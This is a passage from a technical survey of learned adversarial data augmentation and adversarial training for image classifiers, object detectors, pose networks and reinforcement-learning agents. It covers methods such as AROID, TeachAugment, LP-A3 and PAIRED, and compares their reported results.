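Removing diversity had by far the largest effect. The policy network put all its probability on a few options, and REINFORCE could not recover because it no longer sampled the others. The reward for hardness was unchanged, so the loss of coverage caused the damage. In the first version of the paper, Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) gave a standard deviation of 18.9 points for this result, so the harm varied greatly between runs. They did not check whether the few remaining options were the most damaging ones, so the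 experiment shows that collapse can ruin training but not how an attacker that concentrates on the true worst case would perform.

The garlic policy also concentrated heavily, but without similar harm, possibly because the garlic detector trained on the original images at every step. The target network in *AROID* trained only on augmented images, so a collapsed policy could keep it from ever training on ordinary ones. Increasing the penalty's weight beyond its usual value to encourage more diversity brought no clear benefit.

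### Comparing image-specific and shared policies

Li and colleagues compared their policy network with IDBH, the augmentation scheme from *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training*. IDBH applies one policy to all images throughout training. They did not train a version of their own network that ignores the image. The comparison was closest when the IDBH policy had been tuned on the network under test. On CIFAR-10 with the small ResNet, robust accuracy was 50.57% with the image-specific policy and 50.47% with IDBH. On SVHN, the figures were 54.49% and 54.56%, respectively.

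The image-specific policy led more clearly on larger networks, by 55.91% to 55.29% on a Wide-ResNet and by 51.25% to 49.63% on a transformer. According to the 2023 version, IDBH's settings for CIFAR-10 came from the small ResNet, because tuning them on a larger network would have taken too much compute. The larger lead may therefore reflect better tuning to the target network. Finding an IDBH policy took 413 GPU hours even on the small network, compared with 9.5 for the image-specific policy. The faster search is a strong practical advantage, but it doesn't show that worst cases differ much between images.

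The learned probabilities for ten training images differed clearly for erasing, visibly for colour and shape changes, and only slightly for flips and crops. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why shared policies still work reasonably well. A larger policy network did not consistently help. A network with 0.08 million weights gave 50.25% robust accuracy, close to the 50.57% from one with 11 million, so limited capacity was probably not the main obstacle.

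Li and colleagues also tested a policy that still depended on the image but received no feedback from the target network. They saved the policy network at each epoch of one run and replayed the saved copies while training a new Wide-ResNet. Robust accuracy fell only from 55.91% to 55.61%. The saved copies did not respond to the new network's weaknesses, so tracking the target network closely apparently contributed little.

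Much of the learned policy's benefit seems to come from reduced overfitting. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training while still rising on the training images. With random flips and crops, the Wide-ResNet ended 5.6 points below its best robust accuracy, compared with 0.9 points with the learned policy. Adding 50 million synthetic images, which also reduces overfitting, shrank the policy's advantage over flips and crops from 3.65 points to 0.17.

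Li and colleagues measured robust accuracy and found that hardness and diversity both increased during training. They did not compare the chosen transformations with those found by searching for each example individually.

### Setting only the strength for each image

*AdaAugment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapsing onto a few operations by choosing them at random. Its policy network sets only the magnitude $m$ for each image, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the strongest allowed). The policy's input comes from the target network's internal features for the image, so it reflects both the image and the target network's current state.

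The reward compares three losses: $L_{\text{none}}$ on the unaltered image, $L_{\text{full}}$ at maximum strength and $L_{\text{ada}}$ at the chosen strength. It is

$$r=w\,(L_{\text{full}}-L_{\text{ada}})+(1-w)(L_{\text{ada}}-L_{\text{none}})$$

with $w$ falling gradually from 1 to 0 during training. Collecting the terms that contain the chosen strength gives

$$r=(1-2w)\,L_{\text{ada}}+\text{terms that do not depend on } m$$

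Early in training, when $w$ is above $0.5$, the network gets a higher reward for keeping the loss low. Later, when $w$ is below $0.5$, it gets a higher reward for raising the loss, like an attacker. At $w=0.5$, the choice of strength does not affect the immediate reward.

If the loss always grew with strength, a network that maximized the immediate reward perfectly would choose $m=0$ until the midpoint and $m=1$ afterwards. Yang and colleagues instead observed a gradual increase in diversity, and they present it as a curriculum from mild to strong augmentation. The increase may be gradual partly because the network learns slowly, much as Blaas and colleagues suspected for Adversarial AutoAugment. The training algorithm may also contribute, since it is an actor-critic method that adds an estimate of future rewards to the immediate one.

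In their experiments with Wide-ResNet-28-10, the method scored 97.66% on CIFAR-10 and 83.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.18% and 82.75% for TrivialAugment. On ImageNet the scores were 78.2% and 77.9%. These leads are small compared with the effect of training settings. Müller and Hutter had already scored slightly higher on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, using uniformly random strengths.

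The 2024 paper does not test a single schedule of rising strengths for all images, so the benefit of adapting to each image is unknown. Yang and colleagues measured final accuracy and the average diversity of the augmented images over time, but did not measure the gap between the policy and a search over strengths, which would be simple to run by testing several values of $m$ for each image. The policy network may also be unnecessary. *EntAugment* (2024) sets each image's strength from its difficulty and the progress of training, without an auxiliary network, and reports better results than earlier augmentation methods.

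### Rewarding protection instead of damage

A policy can also learn which transformations are most useful for each image. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a policy to protect photographs. A small pixel change can make a face-swapping model fail to copy a person's identity, but compressing or blurring the photograph often destroys the protection. The usual remedy is to build the pixel change with PGD while applying transformations drawn uniformly at random. Yao and colleagues instead trained a policy network to choose the transformation probabilities for each photograph.

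The policy network draws ten sets of six transformations for a photograph, and the program uses each set for one PGD step. The program then applies a separate list of validation transformations to each protected photograph and measures how much the face-swapped output still differs from the output without protection. The average difference is the reward for REINFORCE. This rewards transformations that improve the final protection, even if they are not especially hard, much as AutoAugment rewarded validation accuracy. The face-swapping model stays fixed, so the policy network does not have to adapt to a changing target.

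A reward for damage and a reward for final protection can favour different transformations. Yao and colleagues built protections with one transformation at a time and tested each against all 30. They measured the similarity between the identity in the swapped face and the original person, so lower values mean better protection. Horizontal flips were hard to withstand unless the protection had been built with them. But protections built with flips worked poorly against most other transformations, with similarities of 0.44 to 0.53, compared with about 0.52 for an unprotected photograph. A reward for damage could therefore favour flips, while a reward for final protection would also depend on how little they help against other transformations. The two rewards would be largely similar for blur, because it nearly cancelled ordinary protections, and building a protection with box blur also helped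 against many other transformations.

In one experiment, the policy network gave high probability to Gaussian blur and uniform noise, and almost none to hue changes and solarizing. Capping each transformation's probability at one sixth worked best. Protection was weaker with a higher cap, which let the policy collapse onto a few transformations, and with a lower one, which made its choices too similar to uniform sampling.

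On photographs not used to train the policy, average similarity after transformation was 0.238 with the learned policy, 0.322 with uniform sampling and 0.360 with ordinary PGD. The learned policy also beat uniform sampling, 0.280 to 0.364, on types of transformation that appeared in neither its training nor its reward. Choosing transformations for their usefulness was therefore clearly better than choosing them uniformly, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting to each photograph. Yao and colleagues measured final protection, but not how far the policy falls short of a search for the best transformations for each photograph. They show the learned probabilities only as averages over all photographs, and they did not test a single fixed distribution that favours blur and noise for every photograph.

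## Gradient-trained transformation networks and the problem of destroyed labels

An attacker trained by backpropagation through a differentiable transformation gets a more informative training signal than one trained by REINFORCE. But that signal pushes the attacker towards any transformation that raises the loss, including those that make the input unrecognizable.

### Rotation and occlusion against an object detector

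In *A-Fast-RCNN*, Wang and colleagues attacked Fast R-CNN, a detector that examines many candidate regions of a picture. For each region, the detector condenses the image features into a small grid (6 by 6 cells with 256 channels in one version), then classifies the object and adjusts the box around it. The attackers alter this grid instead of the picture.

The rotating attacker uses three layers to turn the grid into angles for the differentiable spatial transformer described earlier. It learns by backpropagation to make the detector mistake objects for background.

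When the attacker output a single angle, it was often the largest one allowed, 10 degrees. Wang and colleagues therefore split the channels into four blocks and had the attacker output an angle for each. Different channels respond to different features, so this rotates parts of an object in different directions. They did not check whether the largest single angle was the worst, although searching over one angle would have taken little compute.

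Before joint training, Wang and colleagues trained the occluding attacker to reproduce window positions found by a search. They slid a window one third the grid's width and height over each object's features, set the covered features to zero, and recorded the position that gave the highest loss. During joint training, the attacker output a heat map, and the program hid a third of the grid, chosen at random from the half with the highest values.

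The table shows mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007, a photo dataset with 20 object classes. AlexNet and VGG16 are the image networks inside the detector.

| Training | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.0% | 69.1% |
| Rotating attacker | 58.1% | 69.9% |
| Occluding attacker | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| Both attackers | 58.9% | 71.4% |

With VGG16, the two attackers together also raised precision from 66.4% to 69.0% on VOC 2012 and from 25.7% to 27.1% on the larger COCO dataset. Selecting existing hard examples worked about as well as creating them. Training on the regions with the highest loss reached 69.9% on VOC 2007, compared with 71.4% for the attackers, and 69.8% on VOC 2012, compared with 69.0%.

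Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the occlusions, using AlexNet.

| Occlusion during training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0% |
| Random | 57.3% |
| Hardest one found by exhaustive search | 57.7% |
| Pre-trained attacker, frozen | 57.5% |
| Attacker trained jointly with the detector | 58.5% |

The frozen attacker started from the same weights as the jointly trained one, so the one-point difference suggests that it helped to keep updating the attacker as the detector changed. The learned attacker also beat the search it had imitated, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small range of occlusions the search could try. If the search used the same window as in pre-training, it hid only a ninth of the grid, while the attacker hid a third. The larger hidden area could then explain the result, so the comparison does not show that the network finds harder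 occlusions than a search over the same options.

For rotation, the control was random jitter of each region's scale, shape and angle. With AlexNet, precision reached 57.3% with jitter and 58.1% with the attacker. With VGG16, jitter lowered precision to 68.6%, compared with 69.9% for the attacker. The jitter covered different transformations from the attacker's, so some of the difference may come from the types of transformation rather than from how the attacker chose them.

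### Keeping a pose adversary from collapsing

Pose estimation means locating a person's joints in a picture. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training*, trained an attacker to scale and rotate the pictures given to a pose network, and to hide parts of the network's internal features. The attacker receives these features as input, which reflect both the picture and the network's current state. Training collapsed when the attacker output transformations directly, because the attacker easily produced upside-down people, which are usually the hardest case.

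Wang and colleagues had addressed the same problem by tightly limiting the angle. Peng and colleagues instead divided the range of scales into seven bins and the range of rotations into nine, and had the attacker output a probability for each bin. The program draws one scale bin and one rotation bin, then samples the exact value from a narrow normal distribution within each.

In pre-training, the program tries all 63 combinations on each image, adds up the losses for each bin, and divides each sum by the total. The attacker learns to predict these shares. For image A in the earlier example, with losses of 4, 0.5 and 1, the shares would be 73%, 9% and 18%. An attacker that maximizes the loss would instead assign 100% to the first option.

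Repeating 63 tests per picture throughout training would take too long, so joint training compares just one transformation drawn from the attacker with one drawn at random. If the attacker's transformation causes the higher loss, the probability $p$ of its bin rises to $(1+\alpha)p$. Otherwise it falls to $(1-\beta)p$. The other bins' probabilities change to keep the total at 1, and the attacker is trained to match the adjusted probabilities. No gradient passes through the rotation, so the scheme resembles REINFORCE with the random transformation's loss as the baseline.

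This rule does not keep the probabilities proportional to the losses, so the attacker could still concentrate on a few transformations over a long training run. Peng and colleagues limit the effect by applying ordinary random augmentation to a third of each batch. Another third gets adversarial scaling and rotation, and the rest gets adversarial occlusion.

They also plotted the pose network's loss against rotation at several stages of training. The attacker gave higher probabilities to angles where the loss was higher, and the loss became more even across angles as training continued. With random augmentation, the loss stayed high at large angles. This is rare direct evidence that a learned attacker tracks the target network's weaknesses, but the curves combine many pictures and do not show whether the attacker finds the worst angle for each picture.

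On the validation set of MPII, a dataset of everyday activities from YouTube, the pose network located 87.0% of joints correctly when trained with random augmentation. Adversarial scaling and rotation raised this to 87.5%, adversarial occlusion to 87.4%, and the two together to 87.8%. On test data, the full method improved a larger pose network from 90.9% to 91.5% on MPII and from 93.0% to 94.5% on Leeds Sports Pose. The random rotations came from a bell curve centred on zero, so large angles were rare. Choosing uniformly among the attacker's bins might have produced some of the same gain, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

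### When the highest loss means a wrong label

An upside-down person is still a person, but some transformations change an image's correct label or remove the information needed to determine it. The loss alone does not distinguish these transformations from ones that produce useful hard examples.

A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees can look just like a typical 9. If the classifier gives such a 9 a probability of 0.99 for "9" and 0.01 for "6", the turned 6 has a loss of $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, under its label "6". Turned by 30 degrees, the same digit might get a probability of 0.3 for "6", which gives a loss of about 1.2. An attacker that maximizes the loss chooses the 180-degree turn, and the loss for that turn grows as the classifier gets better at recognizing 9s.

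Training cannot remove this loss. If upside-down 6s and upright 9s are equally common and look identical, the classifier does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, so its loss on both stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It also can no longer tell a real 9 from a 6. The attacker can keep gaining from destroyed labels even after the target network has learned the useful hard examples. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* argues that policy weight concentrates on operations whose gradient stays large, which may include destructive ones. Similarly, adversaries that control a simulator can get stuck on tasks that no controller can solve. Destroyed labels might also help explain why exact dataset-level worst cases had no clear advantage over random choice in the experiments of Blaas and colleagues.

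Real digits are less symmetrical than the example assumes. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), a linear classifier trained on rotated digits confused 6s and 9s 13% of the time. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports that a 180-degree turn lowered the consistency of a network's predictions on 6s and 9s by only 2% to 3%, possibly because the network relied on features that people find hard to use. A network can therefore still identify a digit that is ambiguous to a person, which matters for any remedy that uses a network to decide whether a transformation has destroyed the label.

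The problem also affects photographs. Wang and colleagues' occluding attacker hid the wheels of bicycles, and the detector trained against it then mistook a wheelchair for a bicycle.

### Narrow ranges

The simplest remedy is to exclude destructive settings in advance, as Wang and colleagues did with their 10-degree limit. Yang and colleagues' survey of automated augmentation describes rotations of 1 to 30 degrees as helpful for most image classification tasks, and large rotations as usually unsafe for digits. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) dropped rotation for SVHN, the house-number dataset, and also dropped horizontal shifts because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture can look like a 3.

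Such limits require knowledge of the data and can exclude useful transformations. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) lists results with two sets of ranges for TrivialAugment, which chooses transformations uniformly at random. The wide set allows rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30, and horizontal shifts of up to 32 pixels instead of 10. A 32-pixel shift moves a CIFAR image entirely out of view. Yet the wide set raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.54% to 84.33% and left accuracy on SVHN almost unchanged (98.11% compared with 98.05%).

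Random choice seldom picks the destructive extremes, but an attacker that maximizes the loss needs tighter limits or another safeguard.

### A teacher that must still recognize the image

Suzuki's TeachAugment adds a second classifier, the teacher, and rewards the attacker for transformations that the target network gets wrong and the teacher gets right. In the notation used here, the attacker solves

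$$\max_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,T(x;A_\psi),y\big)-L\big(\bar\theta,T(x;A_\psi),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights. The target network minimizes the first term as usual. If both networks give the upside-down 6 a probability of 0.01 for "6", the two losses cancel and the reward is zero. If the 6 turned by 30 degrees gets 0.3 from the target network and 0.8 from the teacher, the reward is 1.20 − 0.22 = 0.98.

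Training repeats the following steps:

1. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the target network's: $\bar\theta\leftarrow0.999\,\bar\theta+0.001\,\theta$.
2. Transform a batch with the attacker, and update the target network to lower its loss.
3. After a fixed number of such updates, transform a new batch, compute both losses, and update the attacker to raise the difference.

The attacker consists of two small networks. One receives random numbers and the class label, and outputs a combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift. The other also receives the colour of each pixel, and outputs a new colour for it. Neither receives the picture as a whole, so the attacker can learn which angles generally make 6s hard to classify but cannot match the angle to a particular 6.

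Suzuki trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 with different objectives for the attacker and kept everything else the same. The table shows test error.

| Attacker's objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No learned attacker | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Target network's loss | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| Target network's loss, with a limit on difficulty | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| Target network's loss minus the teacher's | 2.5% | 16.8% |

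The second row directly measures the label problem. Without a teacher, the attacker produced unrecognizable images, and training against it gave worse results than training without an attacker. Adversarial AutoAugment uses the same objective successfully, but with moderate magnitudes and eight copies of each image.

With the teacher alone, the error on CIFAR-100 was 18.7%, slightly worse than the baseline. When the target network gives the correct class a probability $p$ close to 1, the loss $-\ln p$ provides almost no gradient, because its derivative with respect to that class's score is $-(1-p)$. Suzuki had the attacker maximize $\ln(1-p)$ instead, because its derivative is $-p$, which stays large. This change reduced the error to 17.4%. Further additions, including the reuse of earlier attackers and softened labels, reduced it to 16.8%.

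On ImageNet, TeachAugment had an error of 22.2% with ResNet-50, compared with 23.7% for the baseline and 22.4% for RandAugment. On Cityscapes, where networks label every pixel of a street scene, it raised one network's score, based on the overlap between predicted and correct regions, from 71.7% to 72.1%. RandAugment lowered that score to 71.0% and TrivialAugment lowered it to 71.3%. Training with TeachAugment took about three times as long as usual.

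The choice of teacher matters. Suzuki trained a smaller network with three different teachers.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, same architecture | 4.4% | 21.3% |
| Fixed, stronger network | 3.7% | 21.6% |
| Moving average of the target network | 3.7% | 20.3% |

The stronger teacher was no better than the moving average on CIFAR-10 and was the worst of the three on CIFAR-100. Suzuki suspects that the attacker overfits to a teacher that never changes. A moving average, however, resembles the target network and probably shares many of its failures. If neither network recognizes a legitimate rotation, the reward for that rotation is close to zero. Even a perfectly trained attacker could therefore miss the true worst case, because its reward depends on differences between the two networks.

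TeachAugment still needs limits on the transformations. Each parameter of its geometric transformation can differ by at most 0.25 from the value that leaves the image unchanged, which rules out turning a 6 upside down. When Suzuki used the teacher with transformation networks from an earlier method without such limits, the error rose to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 and 26.2% on CIFAR-100.

### Limiting the loss of confidence

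Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation*, make the target network itself the judge. Their method, LP-A3, has no attacker network. For each image $x$, it takes five gradient steps on the pixels to find an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\|h(x')-h(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ln p(y|x')\ge\ln p(y|x)-\sigma$$

where $h$ stands for the target network's internal features and $p(y|x)$ for the probability it gives to the label. With $\sigma=0.02$, a confidence of 0.90 may fall only to 0.88. The upside-down 6 fails this test, because its confidence drops from nearly 1 to 0.01.

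The loss is $-\ln p$, so the constraint lets it rise by no more than $\sigma$. LP-A3 therefore looks for the largest change that hardly affects the network's answer, rather than the worst case. In practice, a penalty enforces the limit, so the loss can rise slightly more than $\sigma$.

LP-A3 helped most when correct labels were scarce. The table shows accuracy when Yang and colleagues added it to existing training methods.

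| Task | Without LP-A3 | With LP-A3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 400 labelled images | 49.30% | 56.16% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labelled images | 74.31% | 77.11% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% label noise | 21.15% | 40.61% |
| OctMNIST, medical images | 78.67% | 80.27% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels, with Adversarial AutoAugment | 97.09% | 97.20% |

The gain under heavy label noise depended on the training method. With another method, accuracy rose only from 31.0% to 32.55%. On medical images, LP-A3's main advantage was that it didn't reduce accuracy. RandAugment lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on tissue images from 68.28% to 62.03%, while LP-A3 left it almost unchanged at 68.63%.

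Yang and colleagues also varied the margin $\sigma$. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values, and every value they tried beat training without LP-A3. When the margin is too small, the examples can change very little, but too large a margin allows changes that destroy the label.

As a check on the labels, the LP-A3 paper reports how often the current model still classified the altered images correctly. The model was correct more often on LP-A3's images than on those from another adversarial method, even though LP-A3 changed the images more. But LP-A3 had used the same model to enforce its constraint, so this result does not show that a person would still recognize the images.

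The constraint also offers little protection when the model is wrong. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.10, that probability only has to stay above about 0.098 after the image is altered. For unlabelled or mislabelled images, LP-A3 uses a label predicted during training. When that prediction is wrong, the method preserves the wrong class and trains the model on it again. LP-A3 still improved results when few labels were available, which suggests that these mistakes did not outweigh the benefits in these experiments.

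### Sampling hard transformations under a constraint

Hounie and colleagues keep destructive transformations in the allowed set but limit how much they influence training. The target network minimizes its loss on unaltered images, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on its average loss on transformed ones:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\big[\ell(\phi)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad p(\phi)=\frac{\ell(\phi)}{\sum_{\phi'}\ell(\phi')}$$

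The distribution $p$ smooths the worst case by making each transformation's probability proportional to its loss. For image A, the probabilities are 73%, 9% and 18%, the same as under Peng and colleagues' pre-training rule. The expected loss is 3.14, compared with 4 for the worst transformation and 1.83 for a uniform choice. If all three losses fell to a tenth of their values, the probabilities would stay the same, whereas a fixed entropy bonus would make the choice almost uniform.

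The program can sample from this distribution without training a network. For each image, it draws a random transformation and then proposes another. It switches to the new one if the loss is higher, and otherwise switches with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the old. Hounie and colleagues use two such steps. On image A, these raise the probability of −30 degrees from 33% to 61%, not far from the 73% that many steps would give. Each proposal takes one forward pass and no gradient, so the method also works with posterizing and other non-differentiable operations.

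The target network minimizes its ordinary loss plus a weight $\gamma$ times its loss on transformed images. After each batch, $\gamma$ rises if the transformed loss is above $\varepsilon$ and falls if it is below, but never becomes negative. In most runs, $\gamma$ rose at first and fell towards the end. Hounie and colleagues compare this to a schedule that goes from mild to hard augmentation and back, which they say worked better than the alternatives for Blaas and colleagues.

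With the wide ranges, the constrained method reached 97.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.89% on CIFAR-100 using Wide-ResNet-28-10, compared with 97.46% and 84.33% for TrivialAugment. TeachAugment reached 97.5% and 83.2% with the same architecture but a different training setup. On SVHN, the constrained method fell from 98.15% with standard ranges to 98.01% with wide ones, while TrivialAugment did not lose accuracy. This drop is consistent with destroyed labels, because sampling by loss picks extreme rotations of digits more often than uniform sampling does, but it is small.

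Hounie and colleagues also replaced loss-based sampling with uniform sampling under the same constraint, and test error was higher at the same values of $\varepsilon$. The difference was especially large at $\varepsilon=0.8$ on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. In those two cases, however, $\gamma$ had fallen to about zero under uniform sampling, so the model was hardly using augmentation by the end of training. Part of the difference therefore reflects the amount of augmentation rather than the choice of transformations.

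Hounie and colleagues chose the limit $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation in a first set of runs, then adjusted it for other networks and ranges. If the limit is too loose, $\gamma$ falls to zero and the gap between training and test error grows. With the strictest limits they tried, training had not converged after 200 epochs, although the networks still performed well. Destroyed labels could make a strict limit impossible to meet. For example, if they keep the average transformed loss above 0.7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ rises until training ends, giving the unrecognizable images more and more weight.

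## Learned adversaries that set simulator conditions

Robots and game-playing agents also train against learned adversaries. An agent is a network that chooses actions in a simulator, and its return is the total reward it collects in one episode. In this setting, the transformation parameters are properties of the simulated world, such as friction, mass or the positions of walls. Domain randomization, the counterpart of random augmentation, draws new settings at random for every episode, usually uniformly. Simulator experiments are useful here because some compare one adversary with several, or change the adversary's reward while keeping the task the same.

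### Several samplers that push each other apart

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, trained 10 or 15 small networks, called particles, to propose simulator settings. Each particle starts from a random setting and changes it in steps of at most 5% of each parameter's range. The agent trains on all the proposals. The update for particle $i$, with weights $\psi_i$, is

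$$\psi_i\leftarrow\psi_i+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(\psi_j,\psi_i)\,\nabla_{\psi_j}J(\psi_j)+\alpha\,\nabla_{\psi_j}k(\psi_j,\psi_i)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ the number of particles, $J$ a particle's expected reward, and $k$ a number that grows as two particles become more similar. The first term moves particles towards higher reward and lets similar ones share what they have learned. The second pushes similar particles apart, with a strength set by $\alpha$. It separates the networks' weights rather than their proposals, so two different particles can still propose the same friction.

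The reward comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour under the proposed settings from its behaviour under the default ones. A particle receives a higher reward when the discriminator can easily recognize its setting. This reward is an indirect and imperfect measure of difficulty, because an agent may behave differently and still succeed.

In a simulated moon landing, Mehta and colleagues varied only the strength of the main engine, from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Agents trained with uniform sampling failed at low strengths, where landing is harder. Agents trained with the particles did nearly as well as those trained on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. Concentrating on hard settings therefore helped even when a person chose them.

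The particles also tracked the agent's weaknesses. They sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, which the agent was handling badly. By step 800,000 the agent had learned to land with strong engines, and the particles moved on to weak ones. This matches the theory, which predicts that an attacker that keeps up with the agent's learning will cover a narrow range of conditions at any one time but a broad range over the whole run.

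The push between particles did not keep them away from useless settings, the simulator's equivalent of transformations that destroy the label. When the range started at 6 instead of 8, they concentrated on strengths below about 8, where the lander almost always crashes, and the agent learned poorly.

On a task with a robot arm pushing a puck, the particles beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions, which lay outside the training range. On real robots, the agents did at least as well as those trained with uniform sampling, and their results varied less. None of these experiments removed the repulsion term, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from it.

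The shape of the sampling distribution can also matter. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) compares a flexible learned distribution with simpler ones, including a Gaussian and a set of expanding intervals, by the share of the parameter range in which the trained agent succeeds. The flexible distribution did particularly well when the settings the agent could handle formed an off-centre or irregular region. Covering separate groups of bad viewpoints is a similar problem.

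### One adversary or several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue for training against several adversaries instead of one. Their example is a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies a crosswind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or turns. Adding Gaussian noise to a single adversary's choice does not solve this, because the wind stays predictable when the noise is small and cancels out on average when it is large. With several adversaries, some could blow steadily from the north and others from the south.

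Their adversaries add a disturbance to the agent's actions at every time step, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum, rather than setting simulator parameters. Each episode uses one adversary drawn at random from the population, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The objective does not reward variety, so the adversaries differ only because they start from different random weights and learn from different episodes.

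To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries remained robust to both their own and those from other runs. High returns at the end of training are therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the test uses a new adversary, as in Hamm and Mehra's experiments with images.

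They then tested the agents on simulated robots with altered friction, which the adversaries had never controlled. The table gives average returns over eight such tests.

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
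| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Populations clearly helped on Hopper and Half-Cheetah but hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomization was the best method on two of the robots, but it had the advantage of training directly on varied friction and mass. It did badly on Half-Cheetah because the agent became good at low friction at the expense of everything else. With a different friction range, it became the most robust method there too.

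On Hopper, returns rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then roughly declined in tests with up to eleven. Total training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population learned from fewer episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to exploit these undertrained adversaries, but they did not confirm it. They also ask whether one adversary with a random input could replace a population. The implicit generator of Dong and colleagues works this way for pixel changes.

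Juncheng Dong (2023) proves in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* that a group of adversaries can efficiently approximate the inner optimization. Recent experiments also confirm overfitting to the training adversary. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), driving agents often did well against the kind of adversary they had trained with and worse against unfamiliar ones. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* found that training against a single adversary gave unstable results when mass, friction and similar properties were outside the training range.

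Training against more adversaries is not always better, as Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They trained a wind farm controller to turn an upstream turbine slightly out of the wind, so that its wake misses the turbine behind it, while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. In one scheme, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In a second, it trained against all earlier adversaries, and in a third, the controller and adversary learned simultaneously.

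Training against only the latest adversary worked best. In its worst case, the resulting controller produced about 8% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while the other controllers' worst cases were 32% and 39% below that baseline. One possible reason is that, after ten rounds, a controller that draws evenly from all adversaries so far trains against the newest one in only about a tenth of its episodes.

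But controllers trained against many adversaries performed best in nearly every round, both with accurate sensors and with ordinary random errors, whereas those trained against only the latest adversary sometimes lost the ability to operate normally. Quick and colleagues simulated just two turbines without turbulence and tested five wind conditions. The size of the lead is uncertain because they compared the best controller from each scheme, and performance varied widely between rounds.

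### Rewarding regret instead of failure

An adversary that places the walls of a maze can make the agent fail every time by walling in the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore reward it for regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\phi)=U_\phi(\pi_\phi^*)-U_\phi(\pi)$$

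Here $U_\phi(\pi)$ is the expected return of agent $\pi$ under settings $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi^*$ is the best possible agent for those settings. Regret is zero in an impossible maze, since no agent could have done better.

The best possible agent is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates its return using a second learning agent, the antagonist. The adversary designs a maze, and the antagonist and the agent being trained (the protagonist) each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

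| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Best possible | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Several walls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Locked door, hidden key | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A purely hostile adversary gets the same reward from the last two mazes, although the agent can learn from only one of them. PAIRED chooses the maze with several walls. Once the protagonist also reaches 0.8 there, the estimated regret falls to zero and the adversary has to find a new maze. But PAIRED misses the locked door, which has the highest true regret, because neither agent has learned to use the key. Suzuki's TeachAugment has the same weakness when the teacher and the target network fail on the same image.

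Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist cannot gain even by changing their strategies together, but training may never reach one. They tested agents on hand-designed mazes that had not appeared in training, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Training | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
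|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

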